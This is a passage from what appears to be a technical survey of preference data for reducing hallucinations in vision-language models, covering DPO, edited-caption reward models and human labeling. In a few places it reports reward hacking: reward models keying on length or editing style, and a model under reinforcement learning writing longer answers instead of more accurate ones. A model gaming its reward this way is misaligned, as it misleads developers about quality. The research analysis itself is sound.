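The $\sigma$ factor scales the update. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as training separates the two answers. But $h$ measures only how much an answer's probability has changed, not its current probability.

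If each answer is a single word, and the policy starts with a one-in-a-million chance of writing the correct one, training that makes the word 10,000 times more likely still leaves its chance at only 1%. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the rejected word unchanged, the $\sigma$ factor has by then fallen from 0.5 to 0.28. If the correct word starts at 30%, training can triple its chance to 90% and the factor only falls to 0.47. DPO's updates therefore stay strong for the word that was already plausible, but weaken for the implausible one long before the model is likely to write it.

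Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, make a stronger claim. DPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If the starting model gives an answer a probability close to zero and the new policy gives it a non-negligible one, the fraction inside the logarithm becomes very large, and so does the penalty. They conclude that DPO can never learn such an answer.

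A language model gives every word at least a tiny probability, so "never" is too strong. The obstacle is still real, but its size depends on $\beta$. By the formula for the best policy, a one-in-a-million word reaches even odds once its reward exceeds that of the alternatives by $\beta \ln 1{,}000{,}000$. With $\beta = 0.1$ that is 1.4 points, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that people prefer the word 80% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ it is 6.9 points, or 99.9% of the time.

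Training on answers the policy is unlikely to produce can also make a different error more likely. Suppose the model would write "wok" 60% of the time, "bowl" almost 40% of the time, and the correct word, "pot", once in a million. If training pushes "wok" down to 30%, the other words share the freed probability in proportion to what they already had. "Bowl" rises to 70%, while "pot" stays below two in a million. If "pot" had started at 30% and "bowl" at 10%, the same push would have raised "pot" to 52.5%. Real training changes weights that all words share, so the results won't follow these proportions exactly, but the loss doesn't prevent one error from replacing another.

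A rejected answer that the model is already unlikely to write causes a different problem. Cutting its probability from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the loss but doesn't change what the model writes.

### Testing the theory with corrected answers

Yang and colleagues tried to make off-policy corrections learnable by changing the policy before DPO. In their method, OPA-DPO, the policy answers each prompt, and GPT-4V rewrites the sentences that contain hallucinations, changing as little as possible. They then use ordinary fine-tuning on the rewritten answers and a good reference answer for each prompt to make such texts likely under the policy, and run DPO from the fine-tuned model. They call an answer on-policy if the model DPO starts from gives it more than a very small probability, whoever wrote it.

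They used 4,800 prompts and tested each step on LLaVA 1.5-7B:

| Training | Answers with a hallucination, AMBER | Answers with a hallucination, Object HalBench | Objects in the image that the answers mention, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 55.7% | 51.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 28.0% | 52.8% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 23.0% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 13.0% | 47.9% |

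Fine-tuning followed by DPO clearly works best, although the final model also mentions fewer of the objects that are really there. It is harder to say whether this is for the reason Yang and colleagues give. On AMBER, DPO lowered the hallucination rate by 12.1 percentage points without fine-tuning and 11.6 after it, so fine-tuning did not increase the absolute reduction. It did increase the proportional reduction, from a third to a half. The results for the 13-billion-parameter version fit the explanation better, since DPO lowered the rate by 4.3 points alone and 8.6 after fine-tuning.

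Their most direct evidence comes from 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised heavily. DPO alone hardly changed the probability of these texts, as the theory predicts. It moved the model's word-by-word predictions on them only about a tenth as far from the starting model's predictions as both steps did together. Yet DPO alone cut the smaller model's hallucinations by a third or more. The policy seems to have learned what to stop generating from the rejected answers, which it had written itself.

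The two-step model also made two extra passes through the good answers, and no DPO-only run had the same amount of extra training. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the additional training on good answers rather than from those answers becoming on-policy.

### Offline, online and mixed training

Published datasets differ in many ways, so comparing models trained on them is a poor way to learn where answers should come from. Amirloo and colleagues instead trained the same model, LLaVA 1.6-7B, in three ways. Offline DPO used the answer pairs from a published dataset. Online DPO used only that dataset's images and questions, while the model being trained generated new answers and a larger model, LLaVA 1.6-34B, picked the better one. Mixed DPO used either a stored pair or a new one, with equal probability.

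They ran the comparison on POVID, whose errors GPT-4V inserted, and on RLHF-V, whose corrections people wrote. MMHalBench-V grades answers for hallucination, and MM-Vet tests knowledge and reasoning. Higher is better in every column:

| Prompts | Training | POPE | MMHalBench-V | LLaVABench-in-the-Wild | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 86.4 | 2.71 | 79.0 | 43.9 |
| POVID | Offline | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.6 | 40.6 |
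| POVID | Online | 86.5 | 2.94 | 82.6 | 43.3 |
| POVID | Mixed | 88.0 | 3.10 | 82.8 | 42.8 |
| RLHF-V | Offline | 83.9 | 3.26 | 70.6 | 37.2 |
| RLHF-V | Online | 85.4 | 3.27 | 79.7 | 41.0 |
| RLHF-V | Mixed | 85.6 | 3.16 | 78.5 | 41.1 |

On POVID, the stored pairs reduced hallucination more, while the new samples improved open-ended answers more. Mixing them kept most of both gains. This makes sense because the POVID pairs were built around hallucinations, while two random samples may not differ in their hallucinations. On RLHF-V, online training did better than offline training or about as well on all four tests, and mixing added little. Online training had its largest advantage on open-ended questions, where offline training lowered the model's score by more than eight points.

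Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The untrained model scores 79.0 on LLaVABench-in-the-Wild there but 80.9 elsewhere in the paper, so gaps of two points on that benchmark could be noise. Online training also changed both the answers and the judge. When the 7B model judged its own POVID answers, the fresh samples barely reduced hallucination, and the model scored 2.72 on MMHalBench-V, compared with 2.94 under the larger judge.

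These results only partly agree with those of Yang and colleagues. Offline training on RLHF-V matched online training on the hallucination benchmark MMHalBench-V, which would be surprising if off-policy corrections were nearly unlearnable. Yang and colleagues also tested a LLaVA 1.5-7B model trained on POVID and found almost no change on AMBER, from 34.7% to 34.3%. They argue that the errors GPT-4V inserts are not the errors the policy makes. Amirloo and colleagues found clear gains from the same dataset, but they used a newer base model, searched for good training settings, and used different tests. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

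Off-policy pairs also worked in RLAIF-V. Yu and colleagues trained four other models on pairs of answers sampled from OmniLMM-12B. Hallucination fell in all four, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM-12B itself. Both answers in each pair came from the same model, which may matter more than whether that model was the one being trained.

The answers may also need to contain mistakes that the policy makes. Yu and colleagues compared models' scores on eight types of question in a hallucination test. OmniLMM's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with those of LLaVA 1.5-7B. For the two models that wrote about two thirds of RLHF-V's answers, the correlation with LLaVA 1.5-7B was slightly below zero. This could explain why OmniLMM's pairs helped LLaVA 1.5 more than RLHF-V's did, although the correlations are based on only eight data points.

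Changing the loss can also help. Zhang and colleagues trained models on MM-RLHF's answers, which came from much stronger models, and most scores still improved. Their loss includes a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen answer directly. Unlike DPO's loss, this term does not weaken when an unlikely answer becomes somewhat more likely. However, the smallest InternVL model they tested did better without this term.

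### When all of the policy's answers are wrong

A policy trained on its own samples can learn only from answers it can generate. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each MM-RLHF prompt from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, ranked them with reward models, and trained the policy on the resulting pairs. Better reward models gave slightly better results, but every version fell far short of training on MM-RLHF's own pairs.

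They partly blame the reward models, since most had learned from everyday photographs and conversations and judged mathematics or charts badly. The other cause was the policy, which got all eight answers wrong on some hard multiple-choice questions and sometimes gave the same wrong answer each time. If a model has a 2% chance of getting a question right, eight samples will all be wrong 85% of the time. Drawing 100 samples would reduce that to 13% but take more than 12 times the compute, and it wouldn't help if the model had no chance of getting the question right.

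Zhang and colleagues conclude that broad self-improvement is currently unrealistic for small multimodal models, but their experiment doesn't show whether the policy's own samples caused the failures. The successful run used answers from stronger models and labels from people, while the others used the policy's answers and labels from reward models. A run with human labels on the policy's own answers would have shown how much each change mattered.

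RLAIF-V provides a counterexample on a narrower task. OmniLMM-12B both generated and judged the answers, and after training, the share of its image descriptions with an invented object fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. A description makes many claims, so two flawed descriptions can still form a useful pair if one has fewer errors. Two wrong multiple-choice answers can't, because neither is better than the other. Zhang and colleagues saw the same difference between tasks, with noticeable gains on conversations and long answers, where eight samples usually included a reasonable one.

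Even for descriptions, preference labels can't correct a mistake that appears in every sample. If the policy mentions a person every time it describes an empty street, both answers in every pair will contain that error, so no label can penalize it. Yang and colleagues think this is why RLAIF-V needs so much data, and they propose using GPT-4V to correct the answers. With 4,800 prompts, their method, OPA-DPO, brought LLaVA 1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER to 11.6%, compared with 16.2% for RLAIF-V with about 16,000. On the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench, however, OPA-DPO had the higher rate, at 45% compared with 38% for RLAIF-V.

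## Pairs whose better answer is known in advance

If the person making a pair controls how the two answers differ, nobody has to compare them to decide which is better. Adding an object that isn't in the image to a correct description makes the description worse. A model will probably answer worse without the image than with it, and a solution with the wrong final number is worse than one with the right number. These labels take little work to produce and are usually correct. But whatever makes one answer worse can also change its length or style, and a model may learn to recognise those differences instead of the fault.

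### Inserting errors into a good answer

In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) built POVID from 17,000 samples of LLaVA-Instruct, using the existing answers as the chosen ones. GPT-4V made the rejected descriptions by adding objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, changing how objects relate to each other, or altering attributes such as colour. One photograph shows two men in a small boat with a television on board, and the rejected description adds fishing poles. A model might well make this mistake, since boats and fishing poles often appear together.

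For questions that need reasoning, GPT-4V changed the reasoning and changed the conclusion only if the new reasoning required it. A rejected answer can therefore reach the right conclusion through bad reasoning.

Before training, 66.8% of LLaVA 1.5-7B's captions mentioned an object that was not in the picture. After DPO on these pairs, 39.6% did.

The boat example also shows how inserted errors can reveal the label. In the rejected description, both men are watching television, although one is fishing and the other is rowing. A reader could find this suspicious without seeing the photograph. The edits also lengthened the text from 89 words to 107.

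A reward model that Amirloo and colleagues trained on POVID picked the right answer in 99% of held-out POVID pairs but only 24% of RLHF-V pairs. A model trained on RLHF-V scored 86% on RLHF-V and 12% on POVID. Guessing would give 50%, so each model had learned a cue that favored the wrong answer on the other dataset. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the models learned to tell original text from edited text. The chosen answer is the original text in POVID but the corrected text in RLHF-V. When they used a POVID reward model for reinforcement learning, the policy's answers collapsed. A reward model trained on VLFeedback, which ranks unedited answers, did not cause this collapse.

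DPO seems to tolerate inserted errors better. Amirloo and colleagues took 5,000 VLFeedback pairs and replaced each rejected answer with a copy of the chosen one that GPT-4 had corrupted. LLaVA 1.6-7B's score on the hallucination benchmark MMHalBench-V rose from 2.75 to 3.00 after training on the ranked pairs and to 3.33 after training on the corrupted ones. On MM-Vet, the corrupted pairs lowered its score from 43.9 to 38.0, while the ranked pairs left it at 43.2. Pairs whose answers differ only in an invented object don't train the model in other skills.

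### Correcting a bad answer and rewording both

In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) created preference pairs by correcting a model's descriptions of images, using a method called HA-DPO. They had a model describe 2,000 photographs from Visual Genome, whose annotators wrote short notes about many regions of each picture. GPT-4 compared each sentence of the description with the notes and rewrote those it considered hallucinated. The original description became the rejected answer and the corrected one the chosen answer.

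Only the chosen description contains sentences in GPT-4's style, so the style reveals which description is preferred. Zhao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 reword both descriptions three times without changing any details, which gave 6,000 pairs. They added about 10,000 more by turning the descriptions into questions and answers.

MiniGPT-4 began to repeat itself when trained on the unreworded pairs with $\beta = 0.1$. Only 26% of the four-word sequences in its descriptions were distinct, compared with 90% after training on the reworded pairs and 98% before preference training. With $\beta = 1$, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, the gap between the unreworded and reworded pairs almost closed (92% and 95%).

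The chosen and rejected descriptions can still differ in length after GPT-4 rewords both. In a published example about skiers, GPT-4's first rewording of the rejected description has 83 words, and its first rewording of the chosen description has 38. If many pairs look like this one, length will predict the label.

GPT-4 also treated gaps in the notes as evidence of hallucination. It marked the model's descriptions of trees behind the skiers, a blue sky and snow on the slope as false because no note mentioned them, but its own correction put the skiers on "a snowy hill". A policy trained on this pair learns to leave out the trees and the sky, even if both are in the picture. When Zhao and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts on about 250 sentences, 88.3% were right when it had only the notes, as it did for the training pairs, and 95.8% were right after people had filled in missing facts.

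The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. On POPE's random split, which asks whether an object is present, MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose from 51.1% to 86.1%. But it had been answering "yes" to 98.7% of the questions, so a large part of the gain came from answering "yes" less often. In its detailed descriptions, the share of sentences with a hallucination fell only from 47.3% to 44.4%.

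### Answering with the image damaged or hidden

Instead of relying on GPT-4V to invent errors, developers can provoke the policy into making its own.

In a later stage of POVID's training, Zhou and colleagues added random noise to the photograph. For each word of the chosen answer, they gave the model the noisy image and the correct preceding words, then put its most likely next word in the rejected answer. After a mention of a knife, moderate noise made "fork" more likely than the correct word, "plate". With too much noise, the most likely word became "pixel".

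Choosing each word separately can produce nonsense. A "parking meter" could become a "fire meter" because the model goes back to the original text after each word. Amirloo and colleagues point out that the policy would probably never write such phrases, so rejecting them teaches it little.

An alternative, BDHS (bias-driven hallucination sampling), hides most of the image. The model converts an image into a series of vectors, and BDHS blocks a random 99% of them. It then cuts each sentence of the chosen answer at a random point and has the model finish it. The next sentence starts from the original text again, so the two answers keep a similar structure. If a separate text-comparison model rates the new answer as too close in meaning to the original, BDHS tries again. After several failures, it lets the model write the whole answer freely.

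Amirloo and colleagues compared these methods on 5,000 POVID prompts, with the same chosen answers each time. The last column gives the share of objects known to be in a picture that the model's description mentions:

| Rejected answers | POPE | MMHalBench-V | LLaVABench-in-the-Wild | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1% |
| GPT-4V's errors | 88.2 | 2.93 | 81.9 | 71.8% |
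| GPT-4V's errors and POVID's noise | 88.3 | 2.64 | 80.2 | 69.4% |
| BDHS with a noisy image | 88.6 | 2.48 | 84.5 | 75.2% |
| BDHS with a hidden image, prepared in advance | 88.8 | 2.71 | 86.3 | 75.6% |
| BDHS with a hidden image, during training | 88.8 | 2.99 | 85.0 | 74.1% |

Hiding the image worked better than adding noise, perhaps because the model tended to write about the blur when given a noisy image. Pairs prepared in advance led to fuller descriptions but barely changed the MMHalBench-V score. Producing the rejected answers during training improved both.

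Adding POVID's noise to GPT-4V's errors made three of the four scores worse. Zhou and colleagues had found that adding the noise helped the older LLaVA 1.5, lowering the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image from 39.6% to 31.8%. They added the noise in an extra pass through the data after three passes with GPT-4V's errors, so the additional training may have contributed to the improvement.

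Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, used a simpler procedure for about 750,000 pairs in their dataset, MMPR. They kept an InternVL2 model's answer as the chosen one, cut it in half, and had the model complete the first half without the image. To test this, they took RLAIF-V's prompts and chosen answers and changed only how they made the rejected ones. STIC and SeVa, like POVID's noise stage, use altered images. The table gives the share of InternVL2-8B's answers that contain a hallucination:

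| Rejected answers | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 18.4% | 40.6% |
| POVID | 10.5% | 38.5% |
| STIC | 9.4% | 37.5% |
| SeVa | 9.1% | 39.6% |
| RLAIF-V | 7.3% | 32.3% |
| Second half written without the image | 7.6% | 31.3% |

RLAIF-V and the method of continuing cut-off answers performed about equally, since a one-point difference on MMHal-Bench amounts to a single answer. But RLAIF-V checks every claim separately, which took 993 tokens per pair in one comparison, while the continuation method took 571. Wang and colleagues think that damaged images work less well because models rarely see them in training and respond with unusually bad answers. Models are more familiar with text that has no image.

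A model can still answer well without the image. In one MMPR example, the question is where a woman is, and the first half of the answer already places her in a public park with benches and other people. The continuation generated without the image reuses these details and reaches the same conclusion. Its argument is clumsier, but a policy would learn little from this pair about using the image. The chosen answers in this part of MMPR are also longer. They average 211 tokens, compared with 171 for the rejected ones.

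Pairs can also be too easy. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA 1.5-7B on 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers came from weakened images and inserted errors. Ordinary DPO reduced hallucination but lowered the model's general ability. On held-out pairs, the implicit reward rose most for the easiest quarter and stayed lowest for the hardest. General performance improved when Qiu and colleagues gave the easy pairs a larger $\beta$, which limits how far they can move the policy. This improvement is better evidence of overfitting than the difference in rewards, because easy pairs would separate faster in any case. According to the survey by Yu and colleagues, RE-ALIGN instead makes the inserted errors more natural by using retrieved images to guide them.

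### Changing the image and keeping the text

Even when two answers are well matched, it may be easy to tell which is better from the text alone. If the question asks which tall animal with a long neck is in the picture, "giraffe" looks right before anyone has seen the picture. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) builds a test from such questions, using generated pictures in which the expected answer is often wrong. People scored about 98% on the test, and GPT-4o scored 66.2%.

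The training method Image DPO builds each pair by keeping the question and answer the same and damaging the image. A model starts from an existing photograph, chooses an image generator or editor, and writes instructions for a new picture. It then writes a question and answer about the result. A program blurs or pixelates the picture or edits its content, and training teaches the model that the answer fits the undamaged picture better than the damaged copy. Because the text is the same in both halves of a pair, its length and style cannot indicate which half is better.

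Luo and colleagues report that this approach beat other self-improvement methods on their test. They also prove that their loss is an upper bound on the usual reinforcement learning objective, which partly justifies leaving out the ratio that no longer cancels when the prompts differ. The proof does not show how tight the bound is.

The model could also use the damage as a shortcut, lowering the loss by giving every answer a lower probability whenever a picture looks blurred. If the blur leaves the giraffe recognisable, "giraffe" is still the right answer, so the training penalises a correct statement. Editing the image's content avoids this only if the edit changes what the question asks about. The method also depends on the model having answered its own question correctly.

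### Checking the final result against a known one

For mathematics, charts and science questions, a program can compare a solution's final answer with the answer in the source dataset. Wang and colleagues made 2.5 million MMPR pairs this way. They had a model write out its reasoning and then a final answer. They labeled solutions with the right answer as chosen and those with a wrong answer or no clear answer as rejected.

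The comparison needs answers that a program can reliably match to a reference. Wang and colleagues left out general questions about pictures and documents because the reference is often a single word, and a correct synonym or full sentence would count as wrong. A reference can also be debatable. One MMPR question asks why someone might own a teddy bear, coloured pencils and a patterned blanket. The reference answer is that the bear was a gift and the owner is a fan of art. The rejected solution describes these as children's things, which seems at least as sensible.

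A correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It gets another 15% right by luck, so 55% of its solutions are marked as chosen, and 27% of those reach the right option without a valid argument. Lucky guesses are much rarer when the answer is an open-ended number.

Despite such errors, training on both parts of MMPR raised InternVL2-8B's score on the mathematics test MathVista from 58.3% to 67.0%. Training it only to imitate the chosen answers gave 64.2%, so the rejected answers helped too. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered its score by 1.5 points before training but raised it by 2.5 points afterward, which suggests that its reasoning became more useful. On M3CoT, a test of reasoning in several subjects, the score rose from 59.3% to 79.2%, but MMPR includes questions from M3CoT's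 training set.

Models trained on these pairs with DPO alone sometimes repeated themselves and gained little or nothing from writing out their reasoning. Wang and colleagues fixed this by adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen answers. Solutions without a clear ending count as rejected, which may partly explain why rejected solutions average 351 tokens and chosen ones 300.

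### Changing one fact in a caption

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, from October 2026, tests small edits under tight control. Its reward model is a Qwen3-VL model with all its weights frozen and a linear head added. The head averages the model's internal activations over the words of an answer into a vector $h$ and scores the answer as $w^\top h$, where $w$ is a single list of weights. For the 2-billion-parameter version, training changes only 2,048 numbers.

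The chosen answers are captions that people wrote for web images, and a program alters these captions to make the rejected answers. For example, if a caption describes two brown horses and a red fence, the program replaces "red" with "blue". In half of the 15,000 pairs in the main comparison, it changes a single word describing colour, number, size or position. In the other half, it changes every such word, shuffles the sentences, attaches the end of another caption, or uses another image's caption instead. The program can make 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

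The reason for changing only one fact follows from what a linear head learns. With a simple penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, the best head satisfies

$$w = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta\, w^\top d)\, d\big], \qquad d = h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}$$

Here $\beta$ scales the scores. The head is an average of the differences between chosen and rejected answers, with more weight on pairs it still tends to get wrong. If the chosen captions are longer or come from a different author, the average includes those differences too. The captions for the red and blue fences have the same author, sentence structure and number of words, so they differ mainly in the colour of the fence.

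To test what happens without this control, the researchers trained one head to prefer human captions to captions a model had written for the same images. It scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, below the 50% that guessing would give. It had learned to recognise human writing, which doesn't help when models wrote both answers. When they used it to choose among a model's captions, its picks had more hallucinations than random picks would have. Another head, trained to prefer a model's captions to edited copies of them, scored 68.9%. A model can therefore write the captions, as long as both answers in a pair have the same author.

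Captions from other images fail for a different reason. With these as the rejected answers, the ideal score is

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

which measures how much more likely a caption $y$ is for this image $x$ than for images in general. Suppose that 90% of captions are accurate, whatever the image or topic. The 0.9 then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. What remains tells the model whether a caption is about horses, but not whether it describes them correctly. If the rejected caption is instead the same caption with its accuracy reversed, the ideal score for the accurate version is higher by $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$, even though a tenth of the labels are wrong.

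The experimental results are consistent with this. A 2-billion-parameter model trained in full on captions from other images reached 99% accuracy on its training task but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the untrained model's 56.3%. Training on edited captions gave a score of 58.2%.

### Edits compared with AI-labelled pairs

The researchers also trained on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, whose answers and labels both come from models. The table gives the accuracy of the 2-billion-parameter version in percent. The first score covers five categories of Multimodal RewardBench. The last column leaves out VL-RewardBench pairs that overlap with RLAIF-V:

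| Training pairs | Trained part | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench | VL-RewardBench without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with one word changed | Linear head | 57.4 | 70.9 | 74.7 |
| Captions with mixed edits | Linear head | 58.4 | 67.9 | not reported |
| RLAIF-V | Linear head | 54.4 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| RLAIF-V | Language model | 61.3 | 73.5 | 72.7 |

When only a linear head was trained, edited pairs beat RLAIF-V by 3 to 4 points on Multimodal RewardBench. The edited pairs contained more than twice as many tokens, because the captions are longer than RLAIF-V's answers. The larger limitation is the linear head, which learned to order only 55% of held-out RLAIF-V pairs correctly. When the researchers also trained the language model, RLAIF-V did better than the edited pairs on the same benchmark. The result therefore favours edits when only a linear head is trained, but doesn't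 show that they are better training data in general.

A head trained on edits, on a frozen 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On MMRB2, a newer benchmark that includes generated images, the head scored 59.9%. The same Qwen3-VL model scored 64.6% when asked to judge directly, but this takes more computing because the model has to write out its judgements. Human labels played a small part in the method, because the researchers used Multimodal RewardBench to choose which layer of the model the head reads. On the 4-billion-parameter version, reading that layer instead of the last one raised the score by 5.8 points.

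The edits do not fully remove length as a shortcut either. About a third of them change the word count, and training also compares each chosen caption with the rejected captions of seven other images, which can have any length. In the safety category of Multimodal RewardBench, the head on the 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% and the one on the 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%. In related runs, the smaller model's heads tended to score shorter answers higher and the larger model's tended to score longer ones higher, so neither result is strong evidence of how well the heads judge safety.

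### Similar benchmark scores, different rewards

The choice of edits can change what a reward model rewards without changing its main score. The researchers ranked the edited captions by how much each edit lowered CLIP's estimate of the match between caption and image. They trained one head on the quarter of captions with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest.

The two heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, which gives almost no reason to prefer either. They differed more on the hallucination part of VL-RewardBench, where the first scored 72.0% and the second 78.4%. The first did better on reasoning, with 63.4% against 56.8%.

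The kind of edit that causes the gap is less clear. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, but these captions average 150 words. In 43% of the pairs, the edit came after the 77th token, so CLIP could not have detected it. The split therefore separates early edits from late ones as well as obvious changes from subtle ones.

Benchmark scores also poorly predicted how well a head could choose among a policy's answers. The researchers sampled 16 captions per image and kept the one the head scored highest. The captions chosen by heads trained on edits were no better than the policy's ordinary output, although some of the 16 were much more accurate. In a separate test, the heads preferred a caption to a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. Telling a caption from its damaged copy is easier than finding the most accurate of 16 captions that differ in many ways.

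### Pairs from the policy's own errors

The researchers then trained a head on the policy's own successes and failures. For captions, a program checked for mentions of objects that are not in the image, as CHAIR does. For mathematics and exam questions, it compared the final answer with the known answer. This gave 3,462 pairs, about 70% of them from the questions.

Using this head to pick one of 16 captions lowered the share of captions that mention an object absent from the image by 5.1 CHAIR points compared with the policy's ordinary output (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). On captioning prompts left out of training, the reduction was 4.1 points. These reductions come from choosing better captions, since the policy did not change. For the 2-billion-parameter policy on the first set of prompts, the share fell from 34.6% to 31.2%, while always picking the best caption would have brought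 it to 6.6%.

The training labels and the test both came from CHAIR, so the result shows only that the chosen captions mention fewer absent objects from COCO's list. A caption could do this by naming fewer objects overall.

The same head was less accurate at judging other models' answers, scoring 61.5% on VL-RewardBench compared with 67.9% for the head trained on edits. This loss may be avoidable. When the researchers continued training an edit-trained head on 2,400 of the new pairs, using the 4-billion-parameter model, its score rose slightly, from 68.0% to 69.0%. They do not report whether that head also chose better captions.

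Automatic labels made less difference in DPO training of the policy. Before training, 44.6% of the policy's captions mentioned an absent object. This fell to 41.4% with pairs labelled by the automatic checks and to 41.2% with pairs in random order. Pairs picked by an edit-trained head lowered it to 39.0%, but the captions also became 7% shorter. The share of mentioned objects that were absent fell from 8.3% to 7.3% with the automatic labels and to 8.2% with random ones, so the automatic labels may have helped a little.

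*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) replaces the object list with a trained classifier. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, and the classifier estimates how likely each one is to contain a hallucination. These estimates determine which answers are labeled chosen and which rejected. The classifier could catch errors outside COCO's 80 object categories, but its mistakes carry over into the labels.

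The October 2026 experiments also cover generated images. To make a pair, the researchers changed one detail of a prompt and generated a picture from each version with the same random seed, which keeps the pictures otherwise similar. A head trained on these pairs agreed with 56.0% of MMRB2's text-to-image labels. When the rejected pictures came from unrelated prompts instead, agreement was 52.7%, below the 53.2% that results from always choosing the more common label.

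Training on a generator's own errors worked better here too. An object detector checked whether pictures contained the right objects, colours, numbers and positions, and the researchers trained a head on 3,000 of the resulting pairs. When this head chose one of 12 new pictures, its choice passed the detector's checks 5.4 percentage points more often than a random pick. A head trained only on edited captions did 6.5 points worse than a random pick.

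## How people label the answers

Sampled answers come without labels, so an annotator has to look at the picture, read the answers and decide which is better. The quickest method is to pick one of two answers. In slower methods, annotators mark the wrong passages, rewrite them, or score each answer and explain the ranking.

### Choosing between two answers

LLaVA-RLHF uses plain comparisons. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2024), Sun, Shen and colleagues took 10,000 conversations from LLaVA's training data and had their own instruction-tuned model generate new versions of the last answer at a temperature of 0.7. Annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw the image, the conversation so far and two of these answers.

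The annotators first chose the answer with fewer hallucinations. If they judged the answers tied on hallucinations, they chose the one that was more helpful or less incorrect. A dull but accurate answer therefore beats a lively one with an invented object. Without this rule, each annotator would have to decide how much helpfulness makes up for a hallucination.

Sun and colleagues give the cost as $3,000, or 30 cents per comparison, in the main text. In an appendix, they give it as $5,000 including trials, or 50 cents per comparison.

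On a separate set of pairs, the annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, and each annotator independently picks it with probability $q$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.69$$

This gives $q = 0.81$, so about one label in five would be wrong. The reward model that Sun and colleagues trained matched 65% of held-out labels, which they call close to the 69%. But by this estimate, a reward model that always picked the better answer would match 81% of the labels, so theirs could still improve a lot.

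Evaluators preferred the model's answers after it was trained on these labels, but the training did not reduce hallucinations. Three evaluators compared the 13-billion-parameter model's answers to 96 questions before and after preference training. They preferred the trained model's answer on 49 questions, the earlier model's on 11, and neither on 36. On MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 found hallucinations in 55% of the earlier model's answers and 57% of the trained model's.

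With ordinary reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMHal-Bench stayed at 1.8, and Sun and colleagues found that it had learned to write longer answers instead of more accurate ones. The reward model was partly responsible, and giving it human-written captions to check answers against raised the score to 2.1. A label on a whole answer doesn't identify which sentence decided the comparison, and the reward model apparently couldn't infer this from the image.

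### Recording how much better an answer is

When annotators only choose the better answer, their label doesn't record how much better it is. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that annotators for Meta's Llama 3 instead used a seven-point scale to compare answers from two models. The developers drew the models from a pool of the best recent ones and updated the pool every week, so the answers contained mistakes that current models still made.

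Annotators could also correct inaccuracies in the chosen answer, since the better of two answers may still be wrong. If a clock shows ten past four, "five past four" is a better answer than "half past nine", but training on it unedited still pushes the model towards the wrong time.

Ratings of strength can also help identify unreliable labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, participants compared text answers on a five-point scale. Some repeated their comparisons three days later. These participants were so inconsistent about answers they had first called slightly better that the researchers tested models only on pairs labeled "much better". This makes the test labels more reliable but removes the closest comparisons.

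### Marking the wrong passages

In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) built the M-HalDetect dataset by asking annotators to judge the parts of an answer separately. They had the model InstructBLIP describe each of 4,000 COCO photographs four times. Annotators marked passages, often shorter than a sentence, as accurate, inaccurate, analysis or, as a last resort, unsure.

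Analysis means interpretation that cannot be confirmed or ruled out from the picture, such as a remark about the vibrancy of urban life. It needed its own category because when Gunjal and colleagues merged it with accurate text, their reward model gave it very high scores. They suspect this happened because recognising harmless commentary is easier than checking a fact. Using this reward model to choose answers would produce more commentary and less description.

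The reward model was more useful when the categories were kept separate. Using it to choose the best of 64 InstructBLIP answers reduced the hallucination rate by 55% in a human evaluation. Gunjal and colleagues also trained InstructBLIP directly on the marks, using a version of DPO that raises the probability of good passages, lowers that of bad ones and ignores neutral ones. This reduced hallucinations by 41%.

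Annotators could save time by leaving a few words unmarked when a sentence had many parts, and unmarked words counted as accurate. An error they overlooked therefore got the same label as a statement they had checked and confirmed as accurate.

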